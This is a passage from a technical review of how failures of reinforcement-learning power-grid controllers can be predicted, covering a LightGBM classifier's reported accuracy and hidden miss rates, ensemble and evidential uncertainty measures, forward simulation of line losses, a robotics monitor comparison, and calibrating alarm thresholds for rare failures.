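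The researchers used 153,409 snapshots for training, 17,046 for tuning and 18,940 for the final test. Snapshots from one run resemble each other closely, and thirty runs share each scenario. If some of these related snapshots are in the training set and others are in the test set, the model can score well by recognising the week. Splitting by scenario prevents this, because every run of a given week goes into the same set. The reported sizes are exactly what a random draw of individual snapshots would give (18,940 is one tenth of the total, rounded up), so it is worth checking whether this overlap affected the results. A second test set, described below, allows that check.

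They trained five types of model. Three use decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions such as "has line 175 been overloaded for at least two steps?" A random forest combines the votes of many independent trees. XGBoost and LightGBM build their trees one after another, and each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones. The other two, the Category Embedding Model and GANDALF, are neural networks designed for tables of data.

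LightGBM, which did best, adds up the outputs of its trees to get a score z for each of the four classes (survival, or failure in five, three or one steps). It then converts the scores into probabilities:

p(class k) = e^(z_k) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all four classes j)

Suppose the scores are 1.4 for survival and 1.1, 0.7 and 0 for the three failure classes. The probabilities are then about 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Survival is the most likely class, but the total probability of failure is about 60%. An alarm should therefore use the sum of the three failure probabilities rather than the most likely class.

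### What 82% and 87% conceal

The scores on the test set were as follows. The last column gives the result on the second test set.

| Model | Four-class accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Survive-or-fail accuracy | Survive-or-fail, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 73% | 62% | 82% | 82% |
| XGBoost | 80% | 73% | 83% | 83% |
| LightGBM | 82% | 76% | 87% | 87% |
| Category Embedding Model | 79% | 73% | 84% | 84% |
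| GANDALF | 79% | 72% | 84% | 83% |

Four-class accuracy is the share of answers that give the right class. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each of the four classes, so survivals count for a quarter of the score rather than half. Survive-or-fail accuracy checks only whether the model correctly predicted survival or failure, so an answer of "three steps" is correct when the truth is five, because both are failures. A program that always answered "survival" would score 50%, 25% and 50% on the three measures, respectively.

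One version of the abstract gives 86% and 91% instead of 82% and 87%. The lower figures appear in the results table and in the abstract by Lehna and colleagues in the publication database of Fraunhofer, the research organisation where most of them work.

An operator would want the false alarm rate and the miss rate separately, and the paper doesn't report them. They can be worked out approximately if the test set has the same mix of classes as the whole collection. Let s be the share of survivals that LightGBM classifies correctly and f the average share for the three failure classes. Then

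s/2 + f/2 = 0.82 (four-class accuracy)

(s + 3f)/4 = 0.76 (balanced accuracy)

The solution is s = 0.94 and f = 0.70, so the model raises a false alarm on about 6% of the survivals. If d is the share of failure snapshots that it recognises as some kind of failure, the survive-or-fail accuracy gives 0.94/2 + d/2 = 0.87. So d is 0.80, and the model misses about 20% of the failures. Because the published scores are rounded, the false-alarm rate could be off by two or three percentage points and the miss rate by three or four.

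The model misses failures about three times as often as it raises false alarms, which the single figure of 87% doesn't show. Whether a 6% false-alarm rate is high depends on how rare failures are in real operation, and a sample in which half the cases are failures can't show that.

### Why 25 minutes ahead is hardest

When the controller survived, LightGBM assigned survival an average probability of 90%. One step before a failure, it assigned the correct class an average of 81%. Five steps before, it still assigned survival an average of 38%. Lehna and colleagues also describe this as 38% of cases, but their figure plots average probabilities, which can differ from the share of cases. An average of 38% could come from probabilities near 38% for every snapshot, or from probabilities near 100% for some and near zero for the rest.

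Lehna and colleagues attribute the difficulty to sudden events, above all the opponent's attacks, which can destabilise the grid within minutes. The disconnection rule adds to the difficulty. A line disconnects about 15 minutes after it becomes overloaded, so an entire cascade can fit between the 25-minute snapshot and the blackout. The snapshot may then show an ordinary grid. Even a perfect predictor wouldn't predict failure with certainty from such a snapshot, because the attack that causes the failure might not come.

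Unfortunately, 25 minutes is also the lead time at which a warning is most useful. In the illustrative time budget of the previous section, an operator needs 6.5 minutes after the warning to relieve an overload by switching and 16.5 minutes by redispatch. A warning five minutes before failure is too late for both, and one at 15 minutes allows only switching. Yet in the 87%, a five-minute warning counts as much as a 25-minute one. If 38% is close to the share of failures missed at 25 minutes, the predictor misses nearly four in ten at the only one of the three lead times that leaves enough time for redispatch.

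### What the model looks at

Lehna and colleagues ranked the inputs by gain, which measures how much each one improves the trees' predictions. Of the top 30 inputs, 16 were overload durations, meaning the number of steps for which a particular line has had a loading of at least 1. The highest-ranked generator variable came 10th and the highest-ranked consumption variable 27th.

The type of controller ranked 17th, which fits the earlier point that the probability of failure depends on which controller is in charge. But Lehna and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for each controller, so readers can't tell how well the model predicts failures of the learned ones.

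The number of steps since the start of the scenario was also among the most important inputs, which is a concern. If the examples of survival come from runs that later failed, they occur earlier in those runs than the failures, so the model can gain accuracy just by predicting a higher risk of failure as the week goes on. A real grid never restarts on a fixed day, so a predictor in a control room would not have this information.

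The ranking also revealed a weak spot in the simulated grid. The opponent often attacks line 93, which connects substations 21 and 22. When that line is out, nearby consumers depend on a single generator at substation 18, every line between them and the generator overloads, and the cascade takes less than three steps. The controllers can't reduce consumption, so none of their available actions helps. Line 93 was out, or about to go out, in 4,057 of the failures, or about one in ten. The counts for the three controllers are almost equal (1,367 for the do-nothing controller, 1,312 for Senior and 1,378 for the topology agent), as one would expect if their decisions make no difference.

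These failures are easy to predict once the line is out, so they raise the predictor's score, but by then a warning can't prevent them. Lehna and colleagues treat the weak spot as a design error in the simulated grid and suggest letting future controllers disconnect some consumers. They also say that controllers should do everything possible to keep the line from overloading, which would at least prevent the losses that the opponent doesn't cause.

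### Would a plain overload alarm do as well?

Overload durations dominate the ranking, so it is unclear how much machine learning adds to the alarms that control rooms already have for overloaded lines. A rule such as "warn when any line has been overloaded for two steps in a row" needs no training data and is easy to explain to an operator.

The paper doesn't test this, because it compares the five trained models only with one another. Its summary of the failures does show that in three-quarters of them the highest line loading was at least 1.03 one step before the end, so an ordinary overload alarm would have been on five minutes ahead in at least three-quarters of the failures. LightGBM may well do better than that, but the paper gives no comparable figure for overloads 15 or 25 minutes ahead.

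The published figures also don't show how often such an alarm would be wrong. Running it on the same test set would be unfair, because Lehna and colleagues picked the survivals for their high loading, so a rule based on loading would give false alarms on many of them. A fair test would run both the rule and the model at every step of complete new scenarios, adjust them to give the same number of false alarms per week, and count the failures each catches at least 15 or 25 minutes ahead. The model's advantage, if it has one, is probably largest at 25 minutes, before many of the overloads have begun, though its predictions are also least certain at that point.

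Others could do some of this work, since the data are public. The ADR Association describes a released dataset with training, validation and test sets and the same four classes. This would be enough to try simple rules on the selected snapshots, but counting false alarms per week would require new simulator runs.

### The second test set

Lehna and colleagues took another 6,036 snapshots from the validation environment of the 2022 competition, which RTE let them use. On these, LightGBM again reached 87% survive-or-fail accuracy and 76% balanced accuracy. The researchers conclude that no data leaked between the training and test sets and that the model generalises robustly to new scenarios.

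The conclusion about leakage is reasonable, because a model that owed its score to recognising weeks from its training should have done worse on weeks it had never seen. The results support the claim of robust generalisation only for new weeks from the same simulator. Lehna and colleagues call the second set "out-of-distribution", meaning that its data differ in kind from the training data, but it comes from the same simulator and was made for the same competition. It can't show how the predictor would do with a better controller, on a different real grid, or in a failure that the simulator leaves out, such as the rising voltages in Spain. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Power Grids* (Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues, 2024), a survey that shares some authors with the failure study, warns that Grid2Op is "an abstraction from reality" and that so much of the field depends on it that its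 biases spread to the results.

### Graph networks and other successors

Lehna and colleagues proposed graph neural networks as the next step. LightGBM takes each snapshot as input in the form of a table row, with one column for, say, the loading of line 175. What the model learns about that column doesn't apply to a similar line elsewhere. When the controller splits a substation, the columns for its lines stay in the same place, so the model has to infer the consequences from the other columns.

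A graph neural network represents the grid as points (substations, or the separate parts of a split one) joined by lines. Each point v starts with a list of numbers h_v that describes its generation and consumption. In every round the network updates this list using the points connected to v:

new h_v = φ(h_v, sum of ψ(h_u, e_uv) over all neighbours u)

Here e_uv describes the line between u and v, including its loading, and φ and ψ are small neural networks that training adjusts. After three rounds, the list for a substation reflects conditions up to three lines away. The network applies the same φ and ψ everywhere, so what it learns from one overloaded corridor can help with another. Finally, it combines the lists of all points into one and computes the probability of failure from that.

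There is some evidence that graph networks help with related tasks. In a survey of grid control, Hassouna and colleagues find that they work better than fully connected networks on grid layouts they haven't seen and on grids of different sizes. *PowerGraph* (2024), a benchmark for graph networks on power grids, covers the prediction of cascades and criticises earlier machine-learning methods because they often fail to generalise from one set of failures to another. But a cascade predictor predicts what the grid will do after a fault, not whether a particular controller would rescue it.

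The direct successor comes from AI4REALNET, which also helped fund the original study. The project's own report for October 2024 to September 2025, published on CORDIS, lists graph networks "for improved failure prediction" among the key advances. The report gives no accuracy, miss rate, lead time or baseline, so it doesn't show how large the claimed improvement is. The project's publications listed on CORDIS include the 2024 study and several papers on graph-based control, but none of the titles mentions failure prediction with graph networks.

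*AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026), a presentation by the project's coordinator, lists failure prediction among the alarm functions of an open-source platform for control rooms. In February 2026, Bessa planned to integrate the platform's components on a virtual machine at RTE in April and to publish new releases in March and September 2026 and March 2027. LF Energy, the open-source organisation that hosts the platform, describes it on its *AINETUS* page as decision support for operators. The page places the project at the "sandbox" stage and lists "smart alarm management" among the uses planned for later. Neither source reports a test of the failure predictor with operators.

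Lehna and colleagues also envisioned using predicted failures to activate their learned controllers, which currently activate at a fixed line loading. This might let a controller act earlier when the grid is in danger and leave it alone when it is safe. It would also change the controller, and therefore the failures to be predicted, so the 87% would no longer apply.

They did not try this, and a good score does not guarantee that it would work. A 2026 experiment with language models, *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention*, used a predictor that ranked a failing run as riskier than a successful one about 94% of the time. When the predictor was allowed to interrupt runs, one model's performance fell by 26 percentage points, while another's hardly changed. Language-model agents are very different from grid controllers, but the same could happen on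 a grid if an early switch puts a substation into cooldown just before the controller needs it.

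## Predicting failure from uncertainty and from simulation ahead

Lehna and colleagues could train on almost 40,000 failures because their controllers failed so often. An operator whose controller is good enough to deploy may have a dozen. Two other ways to predict failure need far fewer recorded failures, and some versions need none. One measures how little the present state resembles the controller's training data, and the other simulates the grid forward from the present state.

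### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, such as a gust of wind or a lightning strike, and more data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data similar to the current case, and it shrinks as more of that data is collected.

Suppose a controller has run through 10,000 windy winter evenings in simulation and 2% of them ended in a blackout. The risk on the next such evening is close to 2%, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. Now suppose it has run through only three evenings with both high wind and a closed interconnector, none of which ended in a blackout. Three successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level, so the uncertainty here is mostly epistemic.

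Aleatoric uncertainty is already part of the failure probability defined earlier, which averages over all possible weather and demand. Epistemic uncertainty indicates how far to trust that probability, although many proposals use it as if it were itself a probability of failure.

### Measuring unfamiliarity

One way to measure epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks on the same data, each starting from different random weights. The networks end up agreeing where the data are plentiful, because they all have to fit the same examples, but they usually disagree elsewhere, where the data don't constrain them. The spread of their outputs therefore measures how unfamiliar an input is, and computing it requires no examples of failure.

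Networks can disagree about which action to take even when all the actions they propose are good. For example, one might reconnect a line while another splits a substation. The operator can avoid most of these false alarms by comparing the networks' predictions of what will happen next, or of the reward still to come.

An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much compute to train and run as one network. An evidential network is meant to provide the same information from a single network. DAIS's *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a summary from a British-American defence research programme, describes the method as training a network to output the amount of relevant evidence for each alternative. The alternatives could be failure and survival. They could also be the actions a good operator would take, in which case the training data need not contain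 any failures.

With K alternatives, let e_k be the evidence for alternative k, which is never negative. Then

α_k = e_k + 1

S = α₁ + α₂ + … + α_K

p_k = α_k / S

u = K / S

Here p_k is the estimated probability of alternative k, and u is the epistemic uncertainty. The α values are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of K probabilities is. With no evidence, every α is 1, S equals K, and u is 1. As evidence accumulates, u falls towards 0.

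The table below works through three made-up cases in which the network chooses among four switching actions.

| Case | Evidence | α | S | u | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 34, 1, 1, 0 | 35, 2, 2, 1 | 40 | 0.10 | 87.5%, 5%, 5%, 2.5% |
| Unfamiliar evening | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0 | 1.6, 1.2, 1.2, 1 | 5 | 0.80 | 32%, 24%, 24%, 20% |
| Familiar evening, two good actions | 18, 18, 0, 0 | 19, 19, 1, 1 | 40 | 0.10 | 47.5%, 47.5%, 2.5%, 2.5% |

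An ordinary network outputs only the last column. An operator who saw only that column might worry about both the second and third evenings, since no action is clearly preferred on either. The value of u distinguishes the two evenings, because on the third the network has plenty of evidence that supports two actions equally.

The method's weakness is that the network computes its own evidence. Training pushes it to output a lot of evidence where examples are plentiful and consistent, but there are no examples of unfamiliar states to teach it to output little, so it may extrapolate and output strong evidence for those too. According to DAIS, evidential networks have detected unfamiliar inputs in many applications, and accuracy rises when the system passes its most uncertain cases to someone else. Both findings are encouraging, but a grid operator would still have to check that they hold on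 its own grid.

### Strange states and dangerous states

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar states would be a limited predictor of failure. Suppose that 50 evenings out of 1,000 are unfamiliar, and the controller fails on five of those and on ten of the other 950. A detector that flags exactly the unfamiliar evenings catches five of the 15 failures, and 45 of its 50 warnings are false alarms.

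No controller could save the simulated grid of the previous section after the loss of line 93. The training data of a network trained on those runs would include thousands of examples of this failure, so the network's epistemic uncertainty would be low even when a blackout was almost certain. Unfamiliar states can also be harmless. For example, demand during a televised football final may follow a curve that is absent from the training data but stay at a level the grid can easily carry.

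Uncertainty about the consequences of the controller's actions should be a better warning of failure than unfamiliar inputs, because unusual readings that don't affect the outcome need not cause predictions of it to disagree. A recent simulation study compared these two warning signs.

### Uncertainty in a distribution network

A distribution network carries electricity from the transmission grid to homes and businesses. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, trained an RL controller for two simulated distribution networks. The larger one has 907 connection points, 51 solar units, 102 adjustable generators and 13 batteries. The controller sets the generators, the batteries and some equipment that regulates voltage once an hour for a day. Solar output depends on the weather. The aim is to keep costs down without breaking voltage or loading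 limits.

The controller includes an ensemble of critics, which are networks that estimate the reward still to come. Each critic predicts a range of possible outcomes with their probabilities, rather than a single average. Zhang also runs each critic several times with random parts of it switched off, a technique called dropout. For the smaller test network, running five critics four times each gives 20 forecasts for every decision.

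If P₁ to P_B are the B forecasts and P* is their average, the two uncertainties are

epistemic = (1/B) Σ W(P_b, P*)²

aleatoric = (1/B) Σ Var(P_b)

Var is the variance within one forecast. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two forecasts are. With each forecast's outcomes sorted from worst to best, W is the square root of the average squared gap between outcomes at the same position. If two forecasts have the same shape, W is the difference between their means.

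Suppose four critics each forecast the day's remaining cost. If every forecast has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the epistemic uncertainty is 0 because the forecasts are the same, and the aleatoric uncertainty is 400 because each forecast covers a wide range of costs. If the means are 60, 90, 110 and 140, each with a standard deviation of 5, the epistemic uncertainty is 850 because the means differ widely, and the aleatoric uncertainty is 25 because each forecast covers a narrow range.

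Zhang tested the epistemic score on days with sensor noise, falsified measurements, surges in demand, sudden losses of solar power, and load and weather patterns from outside the training data. With ensembles of 5 to 11 critics, a randomly chosen unusual day had a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary day 97% to 99% of the time. This was only slightly better than four standard novelty detectors, which measure only how far the inputs are from the training data and ranked the unusual day higher 97% to 98% of the time.

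The difference appeared when Zhang ranked the days by harm, measured as how much worse the controller did than a reference policy, and compared that ranking with the ranking by each score. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

| Score | Correlation with lost reward | Correlation with extra limit violations |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among critics | 0.61 | 0.46 |
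| Four novelty detectors | −0.22 to −0.16 | 0.04 to 0.11 |

The novelty detectors recognised the unusual days almost perfectly but were no use for predicting failure. Disagreement among the critics was clearly informative, but a correlation of 0.46 is modest, and the controller could still have done badly on many days when the critics agreed.

Zhang then handed control to a conventional optimiser whenever the score passed a threshold. To set the threshold, he collected critical states, meaning test states in which the controller did much worse than the reference policy, and chose a level that a given share of them would score below. With a share of 10%, the optimiser took over in 75.8% of the held-out episodes and removed 94.0% of the excess limit violations in the critical states. With a share of 20%, it took over in 61.5% and removed 88.0%.

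Handing over 75.8% of episodes at random would remove about 76% of the excess, if the optimiser eliminated it in every episode it received. Selecting episodes by the score removed 94%. At the lower handover rate, the score removed 88%, compared with the roughly 62% that random selection would remove. This is a real gain, but an operator who hands over three episodes in four has mostly gone back to conventional control. The share handed over would presumably be lower in ordinary operation, because the study concentrates on unusual days.

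The raw scores also aren't comparable between trained ensembles, so Zhang had to set a separate threshold for each one. A score of 850 doesn't mean that failure is likely, or even that it is more likely than at a score of 400 from another ensemble. The detection and ranking tests give each day-long episode a single score, so they don't show how many minutes of warning an operator would get.

The results on falsified measurements also call for some caution. The score generally rose as the simulated attacker altered the readings more, especially when the attacker had full access to the networks. But the attacks were designed to make the predicted outcome worse, not to keep the critics in agreement. An attacker who knew about the alarm would surely try to do both.

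### Simulating the next hour

A simulation can reveal danger even in a familiar state. The simplest kind tests whether the grid could survive the loss of any single line. Control rooms already run this test on the present state, and running it on a forecast state gives earlier warning.

The computer first forecasts demand and generation an hour ahead and calculates the flow on every line. It then removes one line, recalculates the flows, notes any overloads or disconnected consumers, puts the line back and moves on to the next. A common approximation for the flow on line j after the loss of line k is

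new flow on j = old flow on j + d · (old flow on k)

where d is the share of line k's flow that moves to line j. Suppose line k carries 50 MW, line j carries 66 MW and has a limit of 90 MW, and d is 0.4. If line k fails now, line j will carry 66 + 0.4 × 50 = 86 MW, a loading of 0.96, so the grid passes. If both flows are 10% higher in an hour, losing line k would put 94.6 MW on line j, a loading of 1.05. The grid would then fail the test, although with both lines in service the loading on line j would be only 0.81. The operator has an hour to do something about it, and no overload alarm would have sounded.

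This test needs no recorded failures, but it leaves out the RL controller, which might clear the overload in one step or make it worse. To predict the controller's failures, the simulation has to include the controller, let it respond to the lost line, and run to the end of the hour. Repeating this with different forecasts gives, for each line, the share of runs that end in failure. This is the conditional probability recommended earlier for failures that come without build-up.

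The calculation quickly becomes large. Assume a grid with 200 lines, 100 different forecasts, and ten milliseconds for each calculation of the flows:

| Test | Flow calculations | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| Each line, forecast state only | 20,000 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| Each line, controller running for 12 steps | 240,000 | 40 minutes |
| The same, with a controller that tries 50 actions in simulation at every step | 12.2 million | 34 hours |

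The first test fits into a five-minute step. To fit, the second needs at least eight processors and the third needs about 400. The third case is the realistic one for many grid controllers, since most of the good ones simulate candidate actions before choosing one. An operator could use the quick test to find the ten most dangerous lines and run the full simulation only for those, which would cut the work by a factor of 20. However, the quick test may miss a line whose loss looks mild but which this controller handles badly.

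A hundred runs per line also give only a rough estimate. If the true probability of failure is 2%, there is a 13% chance that none of the hundred runs will fail. An operator who sees no failures in a hundred runs can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the risk is below about 3%.

Learned approximations can save much of the computing time. AI4REALNET (2026) presents a graph neural network that predicts line flows from the generation and consumption at each substation, consistent with the physics of the grid. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) trains a graph network to predict the highest line loading one step after a given action, and the controller uses that prediction to favour safer actions. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), a safety layer checks actions by fast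 simulation while the controller runs.

Both of these controllers use the forecast to choose or block an action, so they belong with the action filters described earlier. A forecast one step ahead usually gives a person too little warning. A learned approximation also brings back the problem of unfamiliarity, because it may be wrong about states unlike the simulated ones it was trained on. Physical equations still apply in unusual conditions, provided that the simulator includes the right ones. More runs of Grid2Op would not have helped it forecast the runaway rise in Spanish voltages, because extra runs do not make up for missing equations.

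A predictor that shares the controller's forecast can miss failures caused by errors in that forecast. Suppose the controller tests its actions in a simulator, using a demand forecast that is 8% too low for the coming evening, and chooses an action that looks safe at the lower demand. If the predictor uses the same simulator and forecast, it will also classify the action as safe. It can catch this kind of failure only if it has a separate forecast or tests a wide enough range around the shared one.

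### Learning a model of the system

If no good simulator exists, or the full one is too slow, researchers can learn a simpler model from recorded runs. Runs that end safely are useful too. Suppose a blackout requires three transitions in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 100. The whole chain happens about once in a million attempts, so a predictor trained on complete failures would need millions of runs. If a tester can observe the system 10,000 times in each of the three starting states, each transition will occur about 100 times. Multiplying the three estimated probabilities then gives a fair estimate of the blackout risk, even if nobody has seen the whole chain.

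This requires the Markov property, which means that the next state depends only on the present one. If a grid that has been strained for an hour behaves differently from one strained for five minutes, the model needs separate states for the two.

The monitors that Skurka and colleagues learn are of this type. They estimate the system's hidden true state from a series of imperfect measurements. For example, in the three-state grid under controller A introduced earlier, a calm grid becomes strained with probability 0.1 at each step. Suppose a sensor reads "high" 80% of the time when the grid is strained and 10% of the time when it is calm.

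The grid is known to be calm at first, and one step later the sensor shows "high". Before this reading, the monitor put the probability of strain at 0.1. It now compares the two explanations:

strained and "high": 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

calm and "high": 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

The probability of strain is therefore 0.08 / 0.17, or 47%. The risk of a blackout within three steps was 13.1% from strain and 2.1% from calm, so the monitor reports 0.47 × 13.1% + 0.53 × 2.1%, or about 7.3%. If the next reading is also "high" and the grid is still running, the same calculation raises the probability of strain to 59% and the reported risk to 8.6%. A predictor that used only the latest reading would report the same risk both times.

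In practice, nobody knows that the probability of becoming strained is exactly 0.1, so the cautious monitors described earlier use a range. The range starts wide and narrows as the learning program counts how often the transition occurs. If it is 0.05 to 0.2, the risk is highest at 0.2, where it is 10.5% after the first "high" reading instead of 7.3%. Skurka and colleagues prove that the computing time grows polynomially, rather than exponentially, with the number of readings.

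The learned model provably approaches the best one as the refinements continue. But after any finite number of simulated runs, a range may leave out the true value, and the monitor is then not guaranteed to be cautious.

These monitors did better in the experiments than model-free ones, which learn to predict risk directly from measurements. But they need the states and possible transitions specified in advance, and the model-free monitors did not have that information. The benchmarks were for autonomous systems, not infrastructure. An engineer could supply the information for a cooling plant with a few pumps and temperature bands, but a 118-substation grid would have about 3 × 10³⁵ topologies even if each substation had only two possible arrangements.

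### Combining the two on a simulated grid

AI4REALNET, the European project on AI for networks, has published code called *RL agent failure forecast* that combines uncertainty and simulation. It predicts a trained controller's failures on simulated grids of 14 and 36 substations.

A forecaster first predicts load and generation one hour ahead. An evidential network estimates epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and the pipeline simulates the loss of lines on the forecast grid. A classifier then combines these results to predict failure. It still needs examples of failures to learn from, but it may need fewer than the LightGBM model of the previous section because its inputs already summarise much of what makes a state dangerous.

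The design makes sense because each part covers a weakness of the other. Simulated line losses can reveal danger in a familiar state, where epistemic uncertainty is low. High epistemic uncertainty can indicate that the controller may respond badly even when the grid passes the line-loss test. The combination would still miss a failure in a familiar state if something other than a lost line caused it, such as a series of poor switching decisions.

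The pipeline can also produce its predictions as explicit rules, which language models write and translate into English. One sample rule requires epistemic uncertainty of at least 0.77. If the pipeline uses the formula given above, S is then at most K / 0.77, so the total evidence is at most about 0.3 times the number of alternatives. With four alternatives, that is 1.2 units, compared with 36 on the ordinary evening in the table, so the rule applies only when the network has almost no evidence.

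An operator can read such a rule and question it, which is hardly possible with several hundred decision trees. But translating the rule into English can introduce errors. If "at least" became "at most", the sentence would say the opposite of what the software does, and an operator who relied on it would worry on ordinary evenings but not on unusual ones. A fixed template can turn "≥ 0.77" into "at least 0.77" correctly every time, so the language model could be limited to explaining why the condition matters.

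It is hard to say how well the pipeline works. The project's periodic report on CORDIS mentions advances in evidential networks and in conformal prediction, a method for setting thresholds from past errors, but gives no performance figures for either. No title on the project's CORDIS publication list describes this pipeline. A useful test would compare the classifier's miss rates, at the same number of false alarms, when it uses only the uncertainties, only the simulated line losses, and both.

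### A comparison from robotics

Robotics researchers have compared these families of methods on the same tasks. *REAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-part monitor for robot arms. A detector uses camera images to estimate the risk that the robot is failing now. A predictor forecasts the detector's internal summary of the scene after the robot's next few movements, and the detector's final stage turns that forecast into an estimate of future risk. The monitor raises an alarm if either the current or the future risk is too high.

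Their main score averages two quantities. The first is the share of a failed run that remains when the alarm sounds, counted as zero if the monitor misses the failure. The second is the share of successful runs with no false alarm. A monitor that always raised the alarm at the start would score 0.5, as would one that never raised it. The table gives results for two robot-control models, OpenVLA and π0, on simulated household tasks. OpenVLA failed in 46% of its runs and π0 in 20%.

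| Method | OpenVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Best monitor using uncertainty about actions | not applicable | 0.628 |
| Best novelty detector | 0.584 | 0.751 |
| Best classifier trained on failures | 0.622 | 0.758 |
| ReAP, detector and predictor combined | 0.701 | 0.780 |

Looking ahead helped more for OpenVLA, where ReAP's score was 13% above that of the next best method, than for π0, where it was 3% above. Two of the three action-uncertainty monitors scored below 0.5 for π0, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have done better. These low scores may be another case of harmless disagreement, since a robot can pick up a cup in many good ways.

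The novelty detector's result for π0 is the most interesting one for an operator with few recorded failures. The detector was trained only on successful runs, yet it scored within 0.01 of the best ordinary classifier, which was trained on both successes and failures. The gap was larger for OpenVLA. Two robot models are limited evidence, and Zhang's novelty detectors ranked harm poorly, so an operator can't assume that a novelty detector will be a good substitute for a classifier trained on failures.

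ReAP's advantage was that it warned earlier. When Liu and colleagues ignored timing and counted only correct predictions, a novelty-based method did better for both robot models. For OpenVLA, ReAP's first alarm came on average 33% of the way through a failed run, compared with 81% for the method with the most correct predictions (a missed failure counts as 100%). They also ran ReAP on a physical robot in three tasks and report that it was effective and added little computing time. For a power grid, an alarm a third of the way through a run would be early enough only if the rest of the run left time to act, which can't be determined from percentages alone.

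## Setting the alarm threshold

A failure predictor outputs a score at every step, and the alarm usually sounds whenever that score reaches a set threshold. A lower threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms, so whoever sets it decides how to trade missed failures against false alarms.

### From a score to an alarm

Fire detection shows this trade-off clearly. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) ran two publicly available detectors on 4,306 camera images, some with fire or smoke and some without.

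| Threshold | First detector, misses | First detector, false alarms | Second detector, misses | Second detector, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.3% | 2.4% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 17.3% | 0.7% | 8.4% | 0.9% |

Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 removes about 70% of the first detector's false alarms but quadruples its misses. At 0.5 the first detector also misses twice as many fires as the second, so an engineer can't reuse one predictor's threshold for another.

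If the score were a true probability of failure, the operator could work out the threshold from costs. Suppose that responding to a warning costs c, a failure costs L, and the response prevents a share v of the failures it is meant for. Responding then pays when

p > c / (v · L)

Suppose bringing in an extra generator costs €5,000, a blackout costs €5 million, and the generator prevents half of the blackouts. The alarm threshold is then a 0.2% probability of a blackout, and on money alone it would be worth responding to warnings of which 499 in 500 are false. This calculation leaves out the limits on an operator's attention, and it works only if situations scored at 0.2% would lead to a blackout 0.2% of the time without the extra generator.

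### Why training on half failures overstates the risk

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often failures happen. For example, a failure should follow one in five of the moments it rates at 20%. The LightGBM model of Lehna and colleagues can't be calibrated for live operation as it stands, because failures made up half its training examples. If a snapshot looks as much like a failure as like a survival, the model should rate it at 50%. That is correct for the training set, but on a working grid nearly all such snapshots would come from safe moments.

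How far off the model would be depends on the base rate, which can be estimated from the recorded runs. Of the 49,860 runs, 39,635 ended in failure, after 540 steps on average. The other 10,225 lasted the full 2,016 steps. Together, the runs contain about 42 million steps, of which 198,000 (0.47%) are within five steps of a failure. For a controller that fails once a year, the base rate is five of the year's 105,120 steps, or about 0.005%.

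On safe test snapshots, LightGBM predicted a 10% chance of failure on average. If it did the same on ordinary steps, its predicted risk would be about 20 times too high in the simulated runs and about 2,000 times too high for the controller that fails once a year.

If the share of failures is the only thing that differs between training and operation, Bayes' rule gives an exact correction. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, writes it as

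corrected p = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·s)

r = (real base rate) / (share of failures in training)

s = (1 − real base rate) / (1 − share of failures in training)

The table applies the formula to a predictor trained on half failures.

| Raw score | Corrected, simulated runs (0.47%) | Corrected, one failure a year (0.005%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.47% | 0.005% |
| 90% | 4.1% | 0.04% |
| 99% | 32% | 0.5% |
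| 99.9% | 83% | 4.5% |

If there is one failure a year, a raw score of 90% means a risk of only about 1 in 2,300. Correcting the score for how rare failures are makes it usable in a cost calculation. It doesn't help the predictor tell failures from safe moments, because the correction never changes which of two moments has the higher score.

The correction is exact only if failures look the same in training and in operation, and safe moments do too. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) calls this assumption label shift. The grid data break it, because Lehna and colleagues picked their safe examples at high line loading. Failures provoked by an opponent program may also break it, if they look different from real grid failures. Under label shift, a randomly chosen failure outscores a randomly chosen safe moment equally often in training and in operation, so a difference between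 the two rates shows that the assumption is false. The correction also assumes that the model's probabilities are correct for its training data, and *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) warns that it may therefore struggle with imperfect models.

The safer method is to recalibrate on fresh data. Engineers run the predictor through complete scenarios, in which failures occur at their real rate, and fit a curve from the raw scores to the observed failure rates. Liu compared this with the formula on models whose training data included artificial examples of the rare class. The formula did not help (the average gap between predicted and observed rates went from 0.090 to 0.096), while a fitted curve reduced the gap to 0.026.

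Liu also measured the damage from discarding common cases until both classes are equally large. On a dataset with 70 common cases for every rare one, the gap rose from 0.008 to 0.395, mostly because only about 50 training examples remained. On a larger dataset with a ratio of about three to one, the gap rose from 0.022 to 0.123, which is a better guide to the effect of the changed mix alone. The grid model had enough data, with over 150,000 training examples, but its mix is much further from reality than the balanced mix was in the three-to-one dataset.

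### How many warnings would be right

Precision, the share of warnings that a failure follows, depends on the miss rate m, the false alarm rate f and the base rate b:

precision = (1 − m)·b / ((1 − m)·b + f·(1 − b))

Suppose that LightGBM's 87% accuracy holds for failures and safe steps alike, so that m and f are both 13%. In the simulated runs, precision is then

0.87 × 0.0047 / (0.87 × 0.0047 + 0.13 × 0.9953) ≈ 3%

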